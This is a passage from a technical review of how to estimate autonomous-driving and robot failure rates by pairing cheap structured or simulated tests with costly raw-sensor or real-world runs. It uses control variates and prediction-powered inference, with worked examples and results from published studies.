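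Newer results are less encouraging. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for six camera-based systems on NAVSIM and on AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that renders images from reconstructed real scenes. The two sets of scores have a rank correlation of −0.6. DrivoR has the highest NAVSIM score (93.7) but gets only 0.349 out of 1 on AlpaSim, while the paper's own system, Lao Siji, gets 88.5 and 0.907. Much of this reversal probably comes from training, because the two best systems on AlpaSim had been trained in that simulator and the others had not. With two other simulators of the same kind, HUGSIM and Odyssey, the rank correlations are 0.31 and 0.09. Training for one benchmark can evidently change its correlation with another a great deal.

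| Scores compared | Input in both tests | Systems | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-simulation and nuPlan closed loop | True positions | 83 | 0.89 (Pearson) | 0.83 to 0.93 |
| First stage only and nuPlan closed loop | True positions | 83 | 0.83 (Pearson) | 0.75 to 0.89 |
| NAVSIM and Bench2Drive | Sensor data | 8 | 0.90 (rank) | 0.5 to 0.98 |
| Displacement error and Bench2Drive | Sensor data | 7 | −0.36 (rank) | −0.9 to 0.5 |
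| NAVSIM and AlpaSim | Camera images | 6 | −0.60 (rank) | −0.95 to 0.4 |

The intervals follow from the coefficients and the number of systems, assuming the systems are independent. The 83 planners come from only five families, so the first two intervals are probably too narrow.

In every row, both tests give the systems the same kind of input, so the correlations suggest only how well a less demanding test can stand in for a more demanding one. They don't measure the effect of changing from object lists to sensor data, which could weaken the agreement further. Cao and colleagues run a public leaderboard that includes planners using either kind of input. In March 2026, the rule-based PDM-Closed led with 56.6 using true positions, and DrivoR followed with 54.5 using sensor data. These are different planners, so the gap of about 2 points does not isolate the effect of the input.

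### Correcting a structured score with a few pairs

A tester who wants one system's raw score can do without other systems altogether. The method is to run many structured tests, run a small number of scenarios with both kinds of input, and add the average difference:

estimated raw failure rate = structured failure rate over all runs + average of (raw − structured) over the pairs

Suppose a planner given object lists fails in 4% of 10,000 simulated runs. The tester draws another 200 scenarios at random from the same source and runs each one twice, once with object lists and once with raw sensor data. The planner fails in 10 of them (5%) with object lists and 18 (9%) with sensor data. The difference is 4 percentage points, so the estimated failure rate with sensor data is 4% + 4% = 8%. This is lower than the 9% measured directly because the 200 scenarios seem to have been slightly harder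 than usual, with a 5% failure rate on object lists instead of 4%.

The precision of the estimate depends on whether the same scenarios fail in both tests. A pair counts as 1 if only the raw run fails, −1 if only the structured run fails, and 0 otherwise.

- If all 10 structured failures also fail on raw data, 8 pairs count as 1 and the rest as 0. The variance of the differences is 0.04 − 0.04² = 0.0384. Dividing by 200 and adding the small uncertainty from the 10,000 structured runs gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.
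- If the failures never coincide, 18 pairs count as 1 and 10 as −1. The variance is 0.14 − 0.04² = 0.1384, and the standard error is 2.6 points.

The estimate from the 200 raw runs alone has a standard error of √(0.09 × 0.91/200), or 2.0 points. In the first case, the paired estimate is as precise as one from about 420 raw runs. In the second, it is only as precise as one from fewer than 120, so the tester would have gotten a better estimate by ignoring the structured results. With these failure rates, pairing helps only if at least 6 of the 10 structured failures recur on raw data.

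### Choosing how much weight to give the structured runs

Pairing does harm in the second case because the estimate gives the structured results full weight, even though they don't predict the raw ones. The remedy is to include a weight, *λ*:

estimate = *R̄*ₙ + *λ*(*S̄*_N − *S̄*ₙ)

Here *R̄*ₙ and *S̄*ₙ are the raw and structured averages over the *n* pairs, and *S̄*_N is the structured average over the *N* other runs. With *λ* = 1, this is the estimate above. With *λ* = 0, it uses the raw runs alone. The best weight is

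*λ* = Cov(*S*, *R*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*S*)]

Statisticians call *S* a control variate, meaning an easier-to-obtain quantity that tends to vary with the harder-to-obtain one and has a more precisely known average. Prediction-powered inference applies the same correction when the easier-to-obtain values are predictions, for example from a machine-learning model. *PPI++* (2023) added the adjustable weight to that method.

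With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(*R*)/*n*) × (1 − *ρ*² × *N*/(*N* + *n*))

where *ρ* is Pearson's correlation between structured and raw results, so a large number of structured runs can remove at most a share *ρ*² of the variance. This correlation is over scenarios for one system, while the benchmark correlations above are over systems. A structured test could rank planners perfectly and still be useless here, if each planner failed in different scenarios on raw data.

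In the example, if every structured failure recurs on raw data, the correlation is 0.73, the best weight is 0.94 and the standard error stays at 1.4 points. If the failures never coincide, the best weight is about −0.09, so the structured runs barely affect the estimate and the standard error returns to 2.0.

A tester can also use the formula to plan a study, as *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) does for the general method. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 820 raw runs without any structured runs, or about 400 pairs with a correlation of 0.73 and the same 10,000 structured runs.

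The tester has to estimate the weight from the pairs, however, and this adds error. *PPI++* describes its estimator as never worse than using the raw-data results alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that this is guaranteed only as the number of pairs becomes large. For normally distributed data and a practically unlimited number of pre-parsed results, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of pairs. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 pairs and 0.07 with 200.

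Using the same pairs to choose the weight and measure the uncertainty also tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. Testers can avoid the bias in the estimate by splitting the pairs in half and using each half to choose the weight for the other. With 200 pairs, splitting raises the minimum correlation to about 0.10.

### Savings on cars and robots

In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used control variates to evaluate a real car. They measured how close it came to other vehicles at intersections in 138 drives, reconstructed each drive in a simulator, and added 781 further simulations. Without the simulations, they would have needed 807 real drives to reach the same precision. They also used open-loop results to estimate nuPlan's closed-loop scores, and simulations to estimate how accurately a four-legged robot follows speed commands.

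*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied prediction-powered inference to two policies for a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. One policy had learned a single task, and the other was a general model trained further on seven objects.

| Test | Cheap and costly results | Pairs | Correlation | Costly tests saved |
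|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, distance to other vehicles | Simulator, road | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| nuPlan, displacement error near long vehicles | Open loop, closed loop | 350 | 0.79 | 51% |
| Robot arm, single-task policy | Simulator, real arm | 60 | 0.72 | over 25% |
| Robot arm, general policy | Simulator, real arm | 60 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Robot arm, general policy, easier starting positions | Simulator, real arm | 60 | −0.05 | none |
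| Four-legged robot, speed commands | Simulator, real robot | 200 | 0.07 | none |

The savings rise with the correlation, but for the robot arm they are smaller than expected from *ρ*², perhaps because Badithela and colleagues fixed the weight at 1 and used intervals that remain valid for small samples. They say control-variate intervals lack this guarantee. In one of their tests, those intervals contained the true average less often as the number of simulations grew.

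Testers can sometimes raise the correlation. Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in both tests and averaged 20 simulated runs, with slightly different starting positions, for each real one. For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small network to predict the real result from the simulated result and the speed command. This raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62, but training the network used a quarter of the pairs, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

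Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, extend the method to unpaired data. They train a network to predict the hard-to-obtain score from a description of the scene, using results from earlier versions of the system or from other places. They then correct its average prediction with a limited number of runs of the current system, which keeps the estimate unbiased even if the network predicts badly. In one test, they had 200 closed-loop runs of a new driving policy and 1,000 from each of five earlier versions. Adding the earlier runs made the variance of the estimate 38.4% lower than with the 200 runs alone. Using results from the United States to help evaluate a policy in Germany reduced the variance by 15 to 20%.

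None of these applications pairs object lists with sensor data. But the formula is the same for any two tests, so the saving depends on how often structured and raw failures coincide. Wong and colleagues' collision counts for their learned planner, PLT, allow a rough estimate. For every 100 collisions with real perception output, the planner had 68 with true positions, 58 of them in scenarios where it also collided with real perception output. If collisions are rare, the correlation is about 58/√(100 × 68), or 0.7, so pairing could save up to half of the raw runs. Adding errors from their scene-aware model to the true positions would raise the possible saving to about 62%, while adding Gaussian noise would lower it to 33%.

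### Disturbances and failures missing from the pairs

When the scores are failure rates, the average raw-minus-structured difference estimates the level gap. Adding a correction measured in clear weather to a structured score in fog therefore assumes that the level gap is the same in fog as in clear weather, meaning that the transfer gap is zero. In the first section's worked example, the level gap was 3.5 points without the disturbance. Subtracting it from the disturbed structured score of 85% gives a predicted raw score of 81.5%, but the actual score was 72%.

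The tester therefore needs separate pairs for each disturbance. The transfer gap is then the difference between the two corrections, so if the structured runs get full weight, the 10,000 additional ones cancel out and the estimate depends only on the pairs. With 200 pairs in each condition and the most favourable figures from the example, the standard error would be about 2 points, so a transfer gap smaller than about 4 points could easily go unnoticed.

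The raw half of each pair also has to resemble the data the system will receive in use. If it consists of rendered images, the test estimates performance on rendered images. Cao and colleagues measured the effect of rendering on LTF, a camera-based planner trained only on real images. On rendered versions of the same scenes, its score for recognizing roads and vehicles fell from 46.0 to 37.6, but its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. When the rendered views came from the displaced positions of the second stage, the recognition score barely changed (36.9), but the planning score fell to 44.2, a loss that pairs taken only from the original positions would not have shown.

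In both papers, Luo and colleagues assume that the scenarios are a random sample of those the system will meet in use. Real test drives often concentrate on difficult or interesting situations, which could make the correction too large or too small for ordinary driving. Luo and colleagues also estimate averages in both papers and leave rare, severe outcomes to future work.

Suppose sensor data causes a failure in one run out of 10,000 that never happens with object lists. The chance of seeing it in 200 pairs is about 2%, and adding structured runs cannot reveal it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester would need about 30,000 pairs, three times the number of structured runs in the example. If the raw and structured results agree in all 200 pairs, the formula gives a correction of zero with no uncertainty. Yet even if 1.5% of runs failed only on raw data, there would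 be about a 5% chance that none of the 200 pairs showed such a failure.
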